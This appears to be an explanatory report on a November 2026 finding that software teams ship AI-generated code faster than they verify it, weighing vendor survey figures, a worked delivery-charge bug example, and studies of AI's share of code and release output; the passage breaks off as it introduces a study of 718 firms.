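# The November 2026 study on shipping and checking AI-generated code

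## What the November 2026 study found

AI-generated code is code that an AI model writes, even if a person edits it afterwards. Some of it comes from assistants that complete a line or a function while a programmer types. The rest comes from coding agents, which are AI systems that plan, write, run and change code over many steps with little human input. Software teams have long checked new code by having colleagues read it, running tests on it, and watching the live system for trouble afterwards. These checks are together called verification.

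The November 2026 study found that nearly all software teams ship AI-generated code, meaning they release it to production, the live system that users depend on, and that their verification has not kept up. Cawley (2026) reported both findings in *Nearly all software teams admit to shipping AI-generated code*, published on the technology news site TechRadar on 21 November.

The study's identity, sponsor, sample and question wording are unconfirmed. Cawley's headline supports only fairly modest conclusions. "Nearly all" is a share of teams, so a team that released one AI-written function counts the same as a team whose whole product came from an agent. The word "admit" suggests that the teams were describing their own habits. Cawley also quotes the phrase "has not kept pace with that shift" about verification. This compares two rates of growth, so teams could be checking far more code than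 they did two years ago and still be falling behind.

The verification gap is the difference between how much code a team ships and how much it has adequately checked. Suppose a team of ten developers proposes 40 changes a week and has just enough time to read them all properly. After adopting AI tools, the team proposes 50. If the reading time stays the same, either ten changes a week ship unread or every change gets a fifth less attention, so a gap opens even though nobody has become careless.

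### A possible source: the TestMu AI report

Eight days before Cawley's article, a company called TestMu AI (formerly LambdaTest) released a report named *State of AI in Quality Engineering 2026*. The headline figure is in the title of the press release, TestMu AI's *81% of Software Teams Have Merged AI-Written Code They Didn't Fully Understand* (2026). To merge code is to accept a proposed change into the shared code that the whole team builds on. In the summary of the Chinese edition, TestMu AI (2026) gave three more figures:

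- 40% of teams have AI writing more than half of their production code.
- 41% automatically check AI-written code before merging it.
- 44% see more defects reaching production.

The timing and theme both fit Cawley's article. If 81% of teams have merged AI-written code without fully understanding it, the share that have merged any is presumably higher, and could well be "nearly all". But the phrase Cawley quotes isn't in the headline or summary of TestMu AI's release, and several other companies published surveys on the same theme in 2026. Without a confirmed link, the two are best treated as separate surveys from the same month.

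This is a vendor survey paid for by TestMu AI, which describes itself as a quality-engineering platform. The company sells a related product and benefits when people worry about unchecked code. The headline and summary give percentages without the sample size, countries or question wording. The percentages are still worth examining because they are more specific than "nearly all" and "has not kept pace".

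The 81% is probably the least informative of the four, despite its place in the title. It counts teams that have done something at least once, and a busy team merges hundreds of changes a year. Programmers were also merging code they did not fully understand long before AI, much of it from colleagues in a hurry. What would help is a comparison with human-written code, and another November survey has one. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reported on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the United States and Europe. LeadDev, a publisher for engineering managers, produced it, and CodeRabbit, which sells an AI tool for reviewing code, sponsored it. Only 26% of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-generated changes as thoroughly as human-written ones. (The other 74% need not be in the dark. Somebody who is fairly confident is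 among them.)

In TestMu AI's figures, 41% of teams automatically check AI-written code before merging, so 59% do not, and 81% have merged code they did not fully understand. Since 59% and 81% add up to 140%, at least 40% of teams must be in both groups, if the same teams answered both questions. These teams have merged code they did not fully understand and have no automatic check before merging. That overlap is more worrying than the 81% figure, because a team can reasonably rely on good tests where its understanding is limited.

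The same method can't show whether the teams with the most AI-generated code are the ones that skip the checks, which is the most important question. AI writes most of the code on 40% of teams, and 59% of teams have no automatic checks. These shares add up to 99%, so the two groups might not overlap at all. On these totals, either all of the heavy users or none of them could be checking their code automatically.

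### How firm is "nearly all"?

Other surveys from 2026 found figures close to Cawley's "nearly all", at least for the use of AI tools. Mascellino (2026), in *AI Coding Adoption Hits 97% but Governance Lags Behind*, reported that 97% of development teams use AI coding tools and that only 30% have full governance of them. SmartBear, which sells testing tools, found in its survey *Closing the AI Software Quality Gap* that 93% of respondents had adopted AI coding tools.

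Developers who use an AI tool don't necessarily ship its output, though. They can ask an assistant for a function, dislike the result and write the function by hand. LeadDev's *AI-generated code sparks production confidence crisis* (2026) reports that 35% of teams will not ship AI-generated code because they cannot assess the risk, which seems to contradict the headline. If those teams ship none of it, "nearly all" is wrong for that sample. It seems likelier that many of them hold back only the changes whose risk they cannot judge and ship the rest, so the same team could be counted in both figures. The right interpretation depends largely on how the survey question was worded.

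Estimates of the amount of AI-generated code are just as sensitive to wording. SmartBear asked respondents what percentage of their code was "written or accelerated by AI tools", and 40% of them said 41% or more. This result may not be comparable to TestMu AI's 40% of teams, because "accelerated" could include code that a person typed with a little help.

### One small change, from writing to production

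The finding that verification has fallen behind is easier to judge if you know how code reaches users. For example, an online shop charges $6 for delivery on every order, and its owner wants to make delivery free on orders of $50 or more.

A developer asks a coding agent to make delivery free for baskets of at least $50 and charge $6 otherwise. The agent finds the file that calculates the delivery charge and adds this condition. The whole job takes a few minutes. However, the shop also accepts coupons, and the owner meant $50 after the coupon, while the new code checks the total before the coupon. A customer with a $55 basket and a $10 coupon should pay $45 for the goods plus $6 for delivery, but the new code charges only the $45.

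A few years ago, the cost of programming would have been a filter at this point. Harjot Gill, the chief executive of CodeRabbit, told Kerner that product managers used to sift ideas before anyone wrote code, because engineers' time was expensive. Now anyone can go from an idea to code, and in Gill's view review is "the only gate left". CodeRabbit sells review, and the shop's process has other checks, but his point about cost is fair. When a change takes an afternoon to write, somebody usually asks first whether it is worth making, and the coupons might have come up then.

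The developer submits the change for approval as a pull request, which shows the lines added and removed and briefly describes the purpose. The extra volume first becomes visible at this stage. In the LeadDev survey, half of respondents said the number of pull requests per developer had risen by at least 25% since they adopted AI coding tools. Pull requests are also getting bigger, Kerner reported, so their number understates how much more there is to read.

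In code review, a colleague reads the proposed change and decides whether the team should merge it. This is the shop's best chance of catching the fault. A colleague who worked on the coupons last year knows that the program keeps two totals and will want to know which one the new rule uses. If the reviewer just sees six tidy lines and approves them, the shop is part of TestMu AI's 81%.

Review has a second purpose, which the software engineer Addy Osmani calls knowledge transfer. Through it, team members learn what their own system does. Developers who submit AI-generated code that they do not fully understand have nothing to pass on, and when the code later fails, the engineer on duty has to work out from scratch what it was for. LeadDev adds that it is hard to say who is accountable for a failure in code that nobody on the team can explain.

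Engineers report a shortage more clearly at code review than at any other step. In the survey that Kerner covered, 45% named review capacity as the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. Some organizations have responded by automating review, and 47% of respondents said that theirs relies on coding agents to review the code those same agents wrote. Only 14% said that their organization had clear standards for reviewing AI-generated code and applied them consistently. Without a standard, in a case like the shop's, each reviewer decides whether to spend two minutes or twenty on six lines about delivery charges.

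Automated tests usually start as soon as the pull request opens, while it waits for a reviewer. A test is a small program that runs the new code on a known input and compares the result with the right answer. The agent wrote three for the delivery rule, with orders of $40, $50 and $60. All three pass, but none includes a coupon. Many teams also use static analysis, which automatically inspects code for faults without running it. It is good at spotting problems such as a password left in the code, but it doesn't catch this error because the condition is valid code, even though its logic is wrong.

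TestMu AI's 41% applies at this point, just before the merge. A team outside that 41% may still test its code later, or by hand, so the figure does not show that the other 59% ship untested software. Tricentis, another seller of testing tools, measured that more directly. According to ERP Today's *AI Made Code Faster* (2026), Tricentis found in June that 60% of organizations deploy untested code to production, down from 63% the year before. This is the only measure here that covers two years, and it fell slightly while AI-generated code was spreading, which counts against the idea that AI has made testing collapse. Organizations were more likely in 2025 than in 2026 to call the untested code an accident. In 2026, 32% cited pressure from leadership to put speed before quality, and 30% said that there was now too much AI-generated code to test fully.

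Teams are spending more on testing, too. In SmartBear's survey 97% of respondents were increasing their investment in it in 2026, and 86% were increasing it by at least 11%. SmartBear still concludes that testing has not kept pace. Both can be true, for the reason that the team with 50 changes a week illustrates: an 11% rise in checking does not cover a 25% rise in code. (Those two percentages come from different surveys, and money is a poor stand-in for the amount of code a team tests, so this shows only how the sums could work out.)

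Once the change has an approval and has passed three tests, the developer merges it. On most code-hosting services this takes a single click, but the team can set the service to block the merge until certain conditions are met, such as approval by a second person. After the merge, the fault becomes harder to remove because other developers start to build on it.

Merged code has not necessarily shipped. Some teams release every merged change within minutes, while others collect a week's worth first. A team can also merge a feature and leave it switched off. This is one more reason to treat the two November surveys separately, since TestMu AI's 81% refers to merging and Cawley's "nearly all" to shipping. A cautious shop would turn on the new delivery rule for a small share of its customers first and compare their orders with everyone else's.

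**Monitoring.** Once the rule is live, the team watches for signs of trouble, such as error messages or a drop in sales. The delivery rule causes no errors, and income from delivery charges falls, as everyone expected. The shop loses $1,200 a day on 200 affected orders, and the accountant may be the first to notice. At that point the fault becomes an incident, a failure in production that harms users or needs urgent repair.

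Problems caused by AI-generated code are apparently common in production. Sauce Labs, which sells testing services, surveyed 400 executives and engineering leaders in the United States for *The Enterprise AI Code Verification Crisis* (2026). *AI is writing your code faster than anyone can check it*, also from Sauce Labs, reports that 80% of organizations had directly traced a production incident, an outage or a customer-affecting defect to AI-generated code. Engineering leaders reported this slightly more often than executives did (82% against 78%). Only 17% said it had happened more than once. If those 17% are part of the 80%, most of the affected organizations had traced exactly one such problem, which is much less alarming than the word "crisis" suggests. The low count may also mean that they are bad at tracing these problems, since a fault is counted only if somebody goes back to the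 pull request and records that an agent wrote the code.

TestMu AI's 44% instead measures a rise in the number of defects that reach production. That rise can come from worse code, weaker checking, or just more code. A team that ships twice as much code, makes mistakes at the same rate, and checks it just as carefully will see twice as many defects.

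## How far the surveys can be trusted

Outsiders can rarely see how a company writes and checks its code, so most figures come from questionnaires. To judge a claim such as "nearly all teams ship AI-generated code", it helps to know who took part, who answered for each team, how the question was worded, and who gains from the answer. Cawley's headline includes none of this. Several other surveys from 2025 and 2026 give more detail, and in some of them the headline percentage differs greatly from the answers people gave.

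### How little "nearly all" requires

Suppose AI writes 5% of all the changes that software teams make, and each change has the same 5% chance regardless of the others. A team that makes 100 changes avoids AI-generated code only if all 100 happen to be human-written. The probability of that is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the probability that the team ships at least one AI-written change is

1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.4%.

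On these assumptions, nearly all teams ship AI-generated code even though people write 95% of the changes. The probability that at least one of 20 changes is AI-generated is only 64%, so asking the same teams about the past week could give a much lower figure than asking about the past year.

It is unrealistic to assume that whether a team uses AI for one change is independent of whether it uses AI for the next, because a team that likes its AI tools will use them again. In the extreme case, one team in twenty uses AI for every change and the rest never use it. If all teams ship the same number of changes, AI still writes 5% of them, but only 5% of teams ship any AI-written changes.

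"Nearly all" holds up well as a statement about the use of AI tools. Dubach collects three estimates in *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved*. DX, which sells tools for measuring engineering work, found that 92.6% of 121,000 developers used AI coding tools at least monthly. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, put the figure at 93%, and Google's research program DORA put it at 90%. DX's *AI in engineering Q2 2026 benchmarks research readout* (2026) gives 95%, based on telemetry, the usage records that tools create automatically, so the figure doesn't depend on anybody's memory. DX adds that developers outside the 95% are also merging AI-generated code. With that many users, a team of ten in which nobody uses AI must be rare.

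### Who took part

Sonar, which sells static analysis tools, surveyed 1,149 people in October 2025 for its *State of Code Developer Survey report* (2026). Everyone in the sample had used AI at work in the past year, so the survey can't show how many developers use AI. Sonar says that 72% of developers who have tried AI coding tools use them every day, but ITPro's *So much for ‘trust but verify’* omits the qualification and gives the figure as 72% of developers. The answers are also more than a year old and describe the tools of autumn 2025.

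Sonar's best-known result on checking is that 48% of respondents always check AI-generated code before committing it, which means recording the change in the project's history. For a random sample, the usual 95% margin of error is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n),

where p is the share of people who gave the answer and n is the number of people. With p = 0.48 and n = 1,149, this comes to about 0.029, or 2.9 percentage points either way. If Sonar had picked its respondents at random, the true share would probably lie between 45% and 51%.

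But people choose whether to answer an online survey, and the formula doesn't account for that. If developers who always check their code were twice as likely to respond as those who don't, the survey would report 48% when the true share was 32%. If they were half as likely to respond, the true share would be 65%. Surveying ten thousand more people in the same way would shrink the 2.9-point margin of error but would not reduce this error.

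The other samples have their own slants. SmartBear surveyed 273 people in January 2026, of whom 83% work on testing and 79% are at software companies. Testing managers are well placed to notice when testing falls behind, but they are also the most likely to want a bigger budget for it. For Tricentis' *2026 Quality Transformation Report* (2026), the polling firm Censuswide surveyed 2,501 people in April at organizations with at least 150 employees. The respondents included investors, who may know little about what gets tested.

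The figures of 97% adoption and 30% full governance that Mascellino reported in June come from a survey for Black Duck, which sells software-security tools. The research firm UserEvidence surveyed 831 software engineers and DevOps professionals (people who release software and keep it running) in March 2026 and did not exclude Black Duck's customers.

### Who answers for a team

These surveys report on teams and organizations, but individuals fill them in, and their answers depend heavily on their jobs. In Black Duck's survey, 74% of top executives said that AI assistants had brought a major improvement in productivity and release speed, compared with 38% of technical contributors. The quality of AI-generated code was rated excellent by 48% of the executives and 8% of the contributors. In Tricentis's survey, 93% of top executives were confident that their testing covers the most critical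 risks, compared with 70% of the people who run testing and releases.

With gaps this wide, the mix of job titles in a sample can decide the result, even if nothing changes on any team. On Black Duck's figures, 56% of a sample split evenly between executives and contributors would report a major improvement. With one executive for every nine contributors, the share would be 42%, which is 14 points lower.

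The contributors are probably better placed to judge whether a particular change was properly checked, since they do the checking. But people also misjudge their own work. Dubach describes an experiment by METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, in which developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI but believed they had been 20% faster. The tools in that 2025 experiment are long out of date, so the slowdown may not apply to today's tools. The misjudgment still matters here because a survey about checking relies on the same kind of self-assessment.

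Executives are much more positive about AI than contributors are, which could also undermine Black Duck's main recommendation. Among teams with full governance of AI tools, 90% reported a major improvement, compared with 44% of the rest, and Black Duck concludes that governance multiplies the benefits of AI. But if executives are also quicker to describe their organization as fully governed, the two answers would be correlated even if governance had no effect. A breakdown by job title within each group would help show whether this explains the difference.

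### What the question said

Only 4% of Sonar's respondents completely agreed with the statement that they trust AI code to be functionally correct. Sonar's headline figure of 96% who "don't fully trust" AI-generated code includes everyone else, even people who somewhat agreed. Sonar's *Developer Survey Report*, which covers companies with more than 1,000 employees and draws on the same data, instead reports that 69% do not trust the code, which presumably excludes people who somewhat agreed. Google Cloud (2025), summarizing DORA's survey for that year, put the share with little or no trust at 30%.

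The share of developers who distrust AI-generated code is 30%, 69% or 96%, depending on which answers count as distrust, and all three figures could describe much the same range of opinion. The 96% figure is the one that spread, but without the word "fully" before "trust", as in Built In's *96 Percent of Developers Don’t Trust AI-Generated Code. What Now?* Like TestMu AI's 81%, it has no comparison with human-written code, and few experienced programmers would completely agree that their colleagues' code is correct.

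The 48% who always check are the people who completely agreed that they always check AI-generated code before committing it. A further 27% seem to have agreed somewhat, which probably means that they usually check. ITPro reported in a headline that nearly half of developers "don't check AI-generated code", but 95% of respondents to the same survey said they spend at least some effort reviewing, testing and correcting what the AI produces.

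The words "before committing" also matter. In the online shop example, the developer might commit the new delivery rule straight away and rely on a colleague to read the pull request. That developer doesn't always check before committing, but the colleague still checks the code before it ships. ITPro also cites an earlier survey by Cloudsmith, which sells tools for managing software packages, in which 67% said they actively review code before deployment. The 48% and 67% figures are compatible because the first refers to checks before committing and the second to reviews before deployment.

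Another of Sonar's figures is easy to misread. The enterprise report says that only 18% of developers at large companies have well-defined guidelines or automated checks to govern AI output. But the full report shows that Sonar asked whether the rules for AI-generated code differ from those for code that developers write. A developer whose company puts all its code through the same strict checks would have to answer no.

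SmartBear asked how concerned people were that application quality is suffering as AI produces more code, and 70% were at least moderately concerned. At the top of its results page, SmartBear presents this concern as an observation, saying that 70% "report degraded application quality". A separate question asked about experience, and 60% said they had seen quality problems because development was moving faster than testing. This is better evidence, but the question included the cause along with the problem, so somebody who had a bad release for any reason could easily say yes.

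Black Duck defines its 30% more clearly. These "fully governed" organizations formally approve their AI coding tools, manage them centrally and actively monitor their use. Another 44% have defined approval policies with limited monitoring, so about three-quarters have some kind of policy. The bigger problem is that the figure measures governance of tools, not verification of code. Whether a company approves and monitors its assistants doesn't determine whether anyone reads its pull requests, so the difference between 97% and 30% doesn't measure the verification gap.

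LeadDev reported that 35% of teams won't ship AI-generated code. The figure comes from a Dimensional Research survey of 309 engineering leaders and practitioners, conducted for Flux, a startup that sells software for tracking code changes. Channel Dive described the same 35% as having AI coding assistants on projects that "have yet to ship", which might just mean that the projects aren't finished. It also reported that about 45% had AI-generated code in production. The two figures look like alternative answers to one question. If so, the 35% have no AI-generated code in production, and 45% is far from "nearly all".

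However, Flux's results are not very consistent. Only 3.6% of respondents said that problems introduced by AI never reach production. If more than half had no AI-generated code in production, more than half should have given that answer. Perhaps Flux asked only some of the respondents this question or offered other answers, such as "don't know". Or many respondents may ship code that an assistant partly wrote and not think of it as AI-generated. Given how high use is in DX's telemetry, the 45% seems more likely to reflect a narrow understanding of "AI-generated" than widespread avoidance of AI tools.

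### Who gains from the answer

Most of these sponsors sell a product meant to fix the problem their surveys describe. SmartBear's results page leads on to BearQ, its AI testing product. Sonar's report ends with a chapter on SonarQube, its code-checking product. According to that chapter, developers who don't use SonarQube are 46% more likely to report that AI has hurt their code quality. That is 16% of non-users compared with 11% of users, a difference of five points. Companies that pay for a code-checking tool probably differ from the others in size, budget and caution, so the tool may not explain even those five points.

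Sponsors can get a useful result without inventing anything, because they choose the questions, the cut-offs and the headline. In its full report, Tricentis says that 30% of organizations ship untested code because they have too much code to test. In the press release, Tricentis (2026) attributes this to the sheer volume of *AI-generated* code. ITPro then published *Enterprises are shipping huge volumes of untested AI-generated code* (2026). But the 60% is a share of organizations, so it doesn't measure how much untested code they ship or how much of that code AI wrote.

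There is still a good case for vendor surveys because they reach hundreds or thousands of practitioners and come out within months, which matters when the tools change this fast. Outside research firms carried out several of them. The sponsors also publish results that do little for their sales. In Black Duck's survey, 81% of respondents rated the quality of AI-generated code as good or excellent, and in Sonar's, 93% reported at least one benefit for technical debt, the backlog of old code that needs cleaning up.

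Studies with different sponsors also point to strain on code review. In Black Duck's survey, 52% named manual review as a bottleneck for AI-generated code, which is consistent with the shortage of reviewers reported in the CodeRabbit-sponsored survey. *AI-generated changes create review bottlenecks in software delivery* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes a JetBrains study that also found pressure on reviews. *GitLab study reveals AI code generation is outpacing controls* (Hale, 2026) reports a similar complaint about governance from GitLab, which hosts code and sells tools for managing its release. *State of AI Impact in Engineering* (Reock) draws on DX's data from more than 500 organizations and describes human review as under strain.

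One badly worded question can't explain all of that agreement. But most of the sponsors profit from the same answer, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they had opposing interests. Google, GitLab and JetBrains are partial exceptions because they also sell AI coding tools and would lose business if customers came to distrust AI-generated code. That makes their reports of problems more convincing than those of a company that only sells testing.

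### Has verification failed to keep pace?

Few of the surveys measure the same thing at two dates, or even compare AI-generated code with human-written code. A survey needs to do at least one of these to show that verification "has not kept pace".

| Survey | Repeated measurement | Comparison with human-written code |
|---|---|---|
| Sonar | None | Effort of review |
| Tricentis | 2025 and 2026, with changes in design | Confidence in delivering good code on deadline |
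| SmartBear | None | None |
| Black Duck | None, but a question on the past year's growth in code | None |
| Flux | None reported | None reported |

The Tricentis surveys come closest to showing a trend, with the share of organizations shipping untested code falling from 63% to 60%. If both samples were random, chance alone could produce a difference of about 2.6 points, only slightly less than this fall. The changes in survey design matter more. Tricentis' *Two-Thirds of Global Organizations Significantly at Risk of Software Outage* (2025) reports that 63% of organizations surveyed across ten countries ship code changes "without fully testing them". In the 2026 report, which covers six countries, 60% "regularly ship untested code". The many teams that test a change a little before running out of time would fit the 2025 description but not necessarily the 2026 one. If Tricentis did ask a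 stricter question in 2026 and still got 60%, testing may have become worse.

Some of the other changes between the two years are hard to believe. DIGIT reported in 2025 that 73% of UK organizations pushed untested code live, and in 2026 Tricentis put the UK figure at 49%. A fall of 24 points in a year, while the overall figure hardly moved, looks more like the result of a different sample or question than a real change in testing. The share of organizations that put their losses from poor software quality at over $1 million a year also dropped, from 42% to 20%, which would mean that expensive quality problems halved while AI-generated code was spreading. It seems safer not to read a trend into any of these pairs, including the 63% and 60%.

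The same goes for Tricentis' claim that organizations used to ship untested code by accident and now do so knowingly. In 2025, accidents accounted for 40%, but the most common reason, at 46%, was the need to release faster, which was already a deliberate choice.

The comparisons with human-written code are mixed. In Sonar's survey, 38% said AI-generated code takes more effort to review than a colleague's code, and 27% said it takes less. Tricentis found that 33% of organizations lacked confidence in delivering high-quality *non-AI* code on deadline, while 21% lacked it for AI-generated code, the reverse of what readers would expect from its headline. Part of this difference may reflect confidence about the deadline rather than the code, because AI writes quickly. Neither comparison shows whether the checks took place.

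Sonar also asked whether AI had changed how organizations review code quality. In response, 36% said their organizations had become more rigorous, 29% were still working out what to change, and fewer than one in five said they had become less rigorous. But there is also more code to check. In Black Duck's survey, 53% said AI had increased their volume of code by more than 25% in a year. Also asking the same people how much their checking had grown would have tested the claim directly.

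DORA and DX have better instruments. DORA runs its survey every year and publishes the wording in *Survey Questions*, which includes a question on how long a proposed change typically waits for feedback from the approval process. If similar people answered it each year, the results would show whether review is slowing down. DX repeats its measurements every quarter, and its *The State of AI Impact in Engineering* (2026) reports that AI's share of code rose from 34% to 52% between the first and second quarters of 2026. DX also says that it can no longer usefully compare AI users with non-users, because too few non-users remain. The amount of AI-generated code is therefore becoming easier to track than the quality of the checks on it.

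"Has not kept pace" is also ambiguous. When review can't keep up, changes can wait in a queue or go through with little or no checking. Only the unchecked changes widen the verification gap. For the online shop, a delivery rule that waits four days for the colleague who remembers the coupons is a nuisance, but it is much safer than one approved in two minutes. Many of the survey results are about bottlenecks, which suggest a queue. O'Reilly's *Coding was never a bottleneck* cites data on 28 million workflows from CircleCI, a company that runs automated builds and tests. Activity had surged in feature branches, the separate copies where developers prepare their changes, while the flow of changes in the shared main version was flat or falling. That also looks like a queue. The evidence that reviewers are overloaded is fairly good, but the evidence that more unchecked code is getting past them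 is much weaker.

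## Measuring how much released code AI wrote

A team can't tell whether its checking has kept pace unless it knows how much AI-generated code there is to check, and there is no standard way to count that code. Suppose that of the 1,000 lines a team merges in a week, AI wrote 300 that nobody changed and 200 that developers then edited, and people wrote the other 500. AI's share is 30% if only the unchanged lines count, or 50% if the edited lines count too. The higher figure is the better guide to how much needs checking, because a developer who corrects one line of a function may not have understood the rest.

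A third method is to count pull requests. Suppose the 1,000 lines arrived in 20 pull requests, of which 4 held only AI-written code, 12 held a mixture and 4 held only code that people typed. AI wrote at least some of the code in 16 of the 20, or 80%, and all of the code in 4, or 20%. The team could truthfully report 20%, 30%, 50% or 80% for the same week. All four figures describe merged code, some of which may never reach a user.

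### Four ways to count

The simplest method is to ask developers. Their answers can cover every tool they use and include private code. But few people keep a tally, so most have to guess. Developers who accept dozens of small completions a day may forget most of them and guess too low, while those whose employers set targets for AI use have a reason to guess high. TechSpot's *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code* reports that Meta, for example, had a target for 55% of code changes in certain groups to be "agent-assisted" in late 2025.

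Telemetry from coding tools avoids the guesswork, but each company sees only its own tools, so its count is too low when developers use a rival's agent or paste in code from a chatbot. The count can also be too high, because developers throw away much of the code they accept. If the AI in the example produced 800 lines to get 500 into the merged code, counting lines as they were written would credit it with 800 of 1,300, or about 62%.

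A third method is to count the labels that coding agents leave in public repositories (the online folders that hold a project's code). Some agents sign the commits (saved sets of changes) that they help to write, and others open pull requests from their own account or give their branches a recognizable name. The count is usually too low, because developers often commit an agent's work under their own name. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, compared public labels with GitHub's internal records for November 2025 and found that the labels identified only 24.2% of the people using autonomous coding agents. Researchers also have to know what each tool's labels look like, and *Agentic Much?* (2026), a study of agents on GitHub, lists more than two dozen tools. Labels can also overcount AI-written code, because a signature covers the whole commit even if a person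 typed most of it.

Classifiers need no cooperation from developers or toolmakers. Researchers train a program on examples of human-written and AI-written code, and it then guesses who wrote new code. If p is AI's true share, d is the fraction of AI-written code that the classifier detects, and f is the fraction of human-written code that it wrongly flags, then

measured share = p × d + (1 − p) × f.

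Suppose a classifier detects 80% of AI-written code and wrongly flags 5% of human-written code. If AI wrote 10% of the code, the classifier would flag 12.5%. If AI wrote 75%, it would flag only about 61%. The two errors cancel out at 20%, so the classifier overestimates AI's share below that point and underestimates it above. Researchers who know both rates can correct for this, but they know them only for the AI models they tested. A new model that writes in a different style could change both.

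### What the 2026 figures count

The best-documented estimate comes from JetBrains' *How Much Code Do Developers Really Let Agents Write?* (2026). Between May and July 2026, JetBrains asked over 15,000 professional developers about the code they had produced for work in the previous month. On average, respondents said agents had fully generated about 47% of it, while they had written 38% with some AI assistance and 27% without any.

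These figures add up to 112% because respondents chose ranges, such as 1–20%, and JetBrains used the middle of each range. A developer whose true split was 90%, 5% and 5% would be counted as 90%, 10.5% and 10.5%, which adds up to 111%. Scaling the three averages down to add up to 100% gives agents 42%, which happens to match Sonar's older estimate of AI's share. Some of the code in the "assisted" category is also AI-generated. Counting that whole category would bring the total to 76%, so AI's true share, based on these answers, is probably between 42% and 76%.

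The 47% is also an average across developers, not across code. If one developer produces 900 lines, 90% of them with agents, and another produces 100 lines, 10% with agents, their average is 50%, but agents wrote 820 of the 1,000 lines. If heavy users of agents produce more code than their colleagues, which seems likely, 47% understates agents' share of all code. On the other hand, "produced" includes code that nobody merged.

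Only about 22% of developers generate more than 80% of their code with agents. The share is 32–35% in China, Japan and South Korea, and around 16% in Europe and the UK. JetBrains, which sells AI coding tools, weighted the survey answers so that its own customers would not dominate.

Google's figures are higher and less well defined. According to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*, AI generates 75% of the company's new code, up from 25% in October 2024, and human developers then review it. But Google DeepMind, the company's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026).

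The two figures are compatible because the 75% measures who wrote the code and the 88% measures whether a person was involved. In the online shop example, the agent wrote every line of the new delivery rule, but a developer told it what to do, so the change would count toward both figures. Agents made the remaining 12% or so of changes without being steered. These may matter more for checking, since nobody had the purpose of the change in mind while the agent was writing it.

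*Pichai diz que medir o código escrito por IA já não faz* (Fraga, 2026) reports that Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, now considers the percentage of code written by AI less relevant, and that the company tracks productivity and quality instead. That is reasonable, since the percentage is nearing its ceiling and a rise from 75% to 90% would provide little evidence about the code's quality.

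Estimates from public repositories are much lower. Demirer and colleagues found that by early 2026 one tool, Claude Code, had signed or authored more than 5% of all public commits, which they call "almost certainly an undercount". A peer-reviewed study in *Science* used a classifier to look for AI assistance in more than 30 million Python contributions from roughly 160,000 developers on GitHub. About a third of new functions in the United States were written with AI support by the end of 2024, according to Utrecht University's *Productivity of AI use in software coding not equal among users*. Most of today's coding agents did not exist then, so the study is better evidence of how early the shift began than of how much code AI writes now.

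### Does more code mean more releases?

If AI doubled the amount of code but only slightly increased what teams released, the number of unchecked changes reaching users might be much smaller than the amount of code suggests. Demirer and colleagues tested how far the extra code gets. They combined GitHub activity with Microsoft's usage records for more than 100,000 developers and studied three kinds of tool:

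- **Autocomplete** suggests code as the developer types.
- **Sync agents** write and edit code while the developer watches.
- **Async agents** work on a task alone and come back with a pull request.

They matched each developer who adopted a tool with one who had not adopted it and was similarly active in the same week a year earlier. They then compared how much each developer's output had changed by 21–30 weeks after adoption. Using the previous year helps because many apparent non-users today may be using AI without leaving a trace. But any other change on GitHub during the year could look like an effect of AI.

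To see how large such errors might be, the researchers repeated the analysis for two tools without AI. Developers who subscribed to GitHub Pro showed no lasting rise in commits, while those who adopted Docker, a tool for packaging software, made about 23% more. Docker may itself make people more productive, so 23% is a cautious upper limit on the error. It is far below the 109% the researchers found for sync agents.

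| Tool | Lines changed | Files | Commits | Pull requests | Projects | Releases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autocomplete | +228% | +51% | +36% | +11% | +14% | +10% |
| Sync agents | +741% | +187% | +109% | +65% | +26% | +20% |
| Async agents | +658% | +52% | +34% | +72% | +14% | Not measured |

News reports on this study give different numbers, but they all come from this table. LeadDev reported 741% more lines, 65% more pull requests and 20% more releases, which is the row for sync agents (though LeadDev attributed the 741% to autonomous agents). MIT Sloan reported 180% more coding activity, 50% more projects and 30% more releases, which are the totals for commits, projects and releases across all three kinds of tool. Robeco's *Code vs. ship*, an investment newsletter, reported nearly 300% more files and 30% more releases, which are also column totals. Combining the sync-agent figures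 with the totals would be a mistake, because the 30% increase in releases goes with a total of about 1,630% more lines, not 741%.

The totals are less precise than the figures in individual rows because they add the gains of users who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to those of users who adopted agents in 2025. This assumes that the effects of the two tools can simply be added together.

These percentages also give every developer equal weight. If one developer goes from 10 commits a week to 20 and another from 90 to 99, the average gain is 55%, but together they make only 19% more commits. In the study, sync agents raised commits by 217% among the least active quarter of developers and by 62% among the most active. A company's total output will therefore probably rise by less than the average gain.

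The result for releases is the least certain. Claude Code users released 29% more, but the estimates for GitHub's sync agent and OpenAI's Codex were close to zero. The researchers also had to leave out anyone who had released nothing in the weeks before adoption, which removed most of the sample. The results therefore exclude anyone who used an agent to finish and release a first product.

To explain why the gains shrink, Demirer and colleagues model software production as a chain of stages, each of which combines the output of the previous stage with human effort. If one stage's output grows by a factor A, the next stage's output grows by

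G = [θA^ρ + (1 − θ)]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

Here θ measures how strongly a stage depends on what the previous one delivers, and σ measures how easily extra deliveries can replace human effort. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, so ρ = −3. Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28, for which the formula gives 54% more files, close to the 51% in the data. Applying it four more times gives 9% more releases, compared with 10% in the data.

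With these values, even an unlimited supply of code would raise releases by less than 10% if human effort at every later stage stayed the same. Sync agents have already exceeded that limit, raising releases by 20%. The researchers attribute this to agents also helping with later stages, such as preparing commits and pull requests. But the model cannot show which kind of human work limits releases. It could be code review, testing, design, or deciding what to build.

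### Is slow checking the reason?

*Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026), a separate study that cites Demirer and colleagues, looks at this more directly. Ars Technica covered it in October 2026. The researchers, both at Harvard, used records from 718 firms between January 2021 and March 2026, supplied by Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking the work of engineering teams. Chen and Stratton compared firms that adopted AI tools with firms that adopted them later or not at all, assuming that the two groups would otherwise have developed in similar ways.

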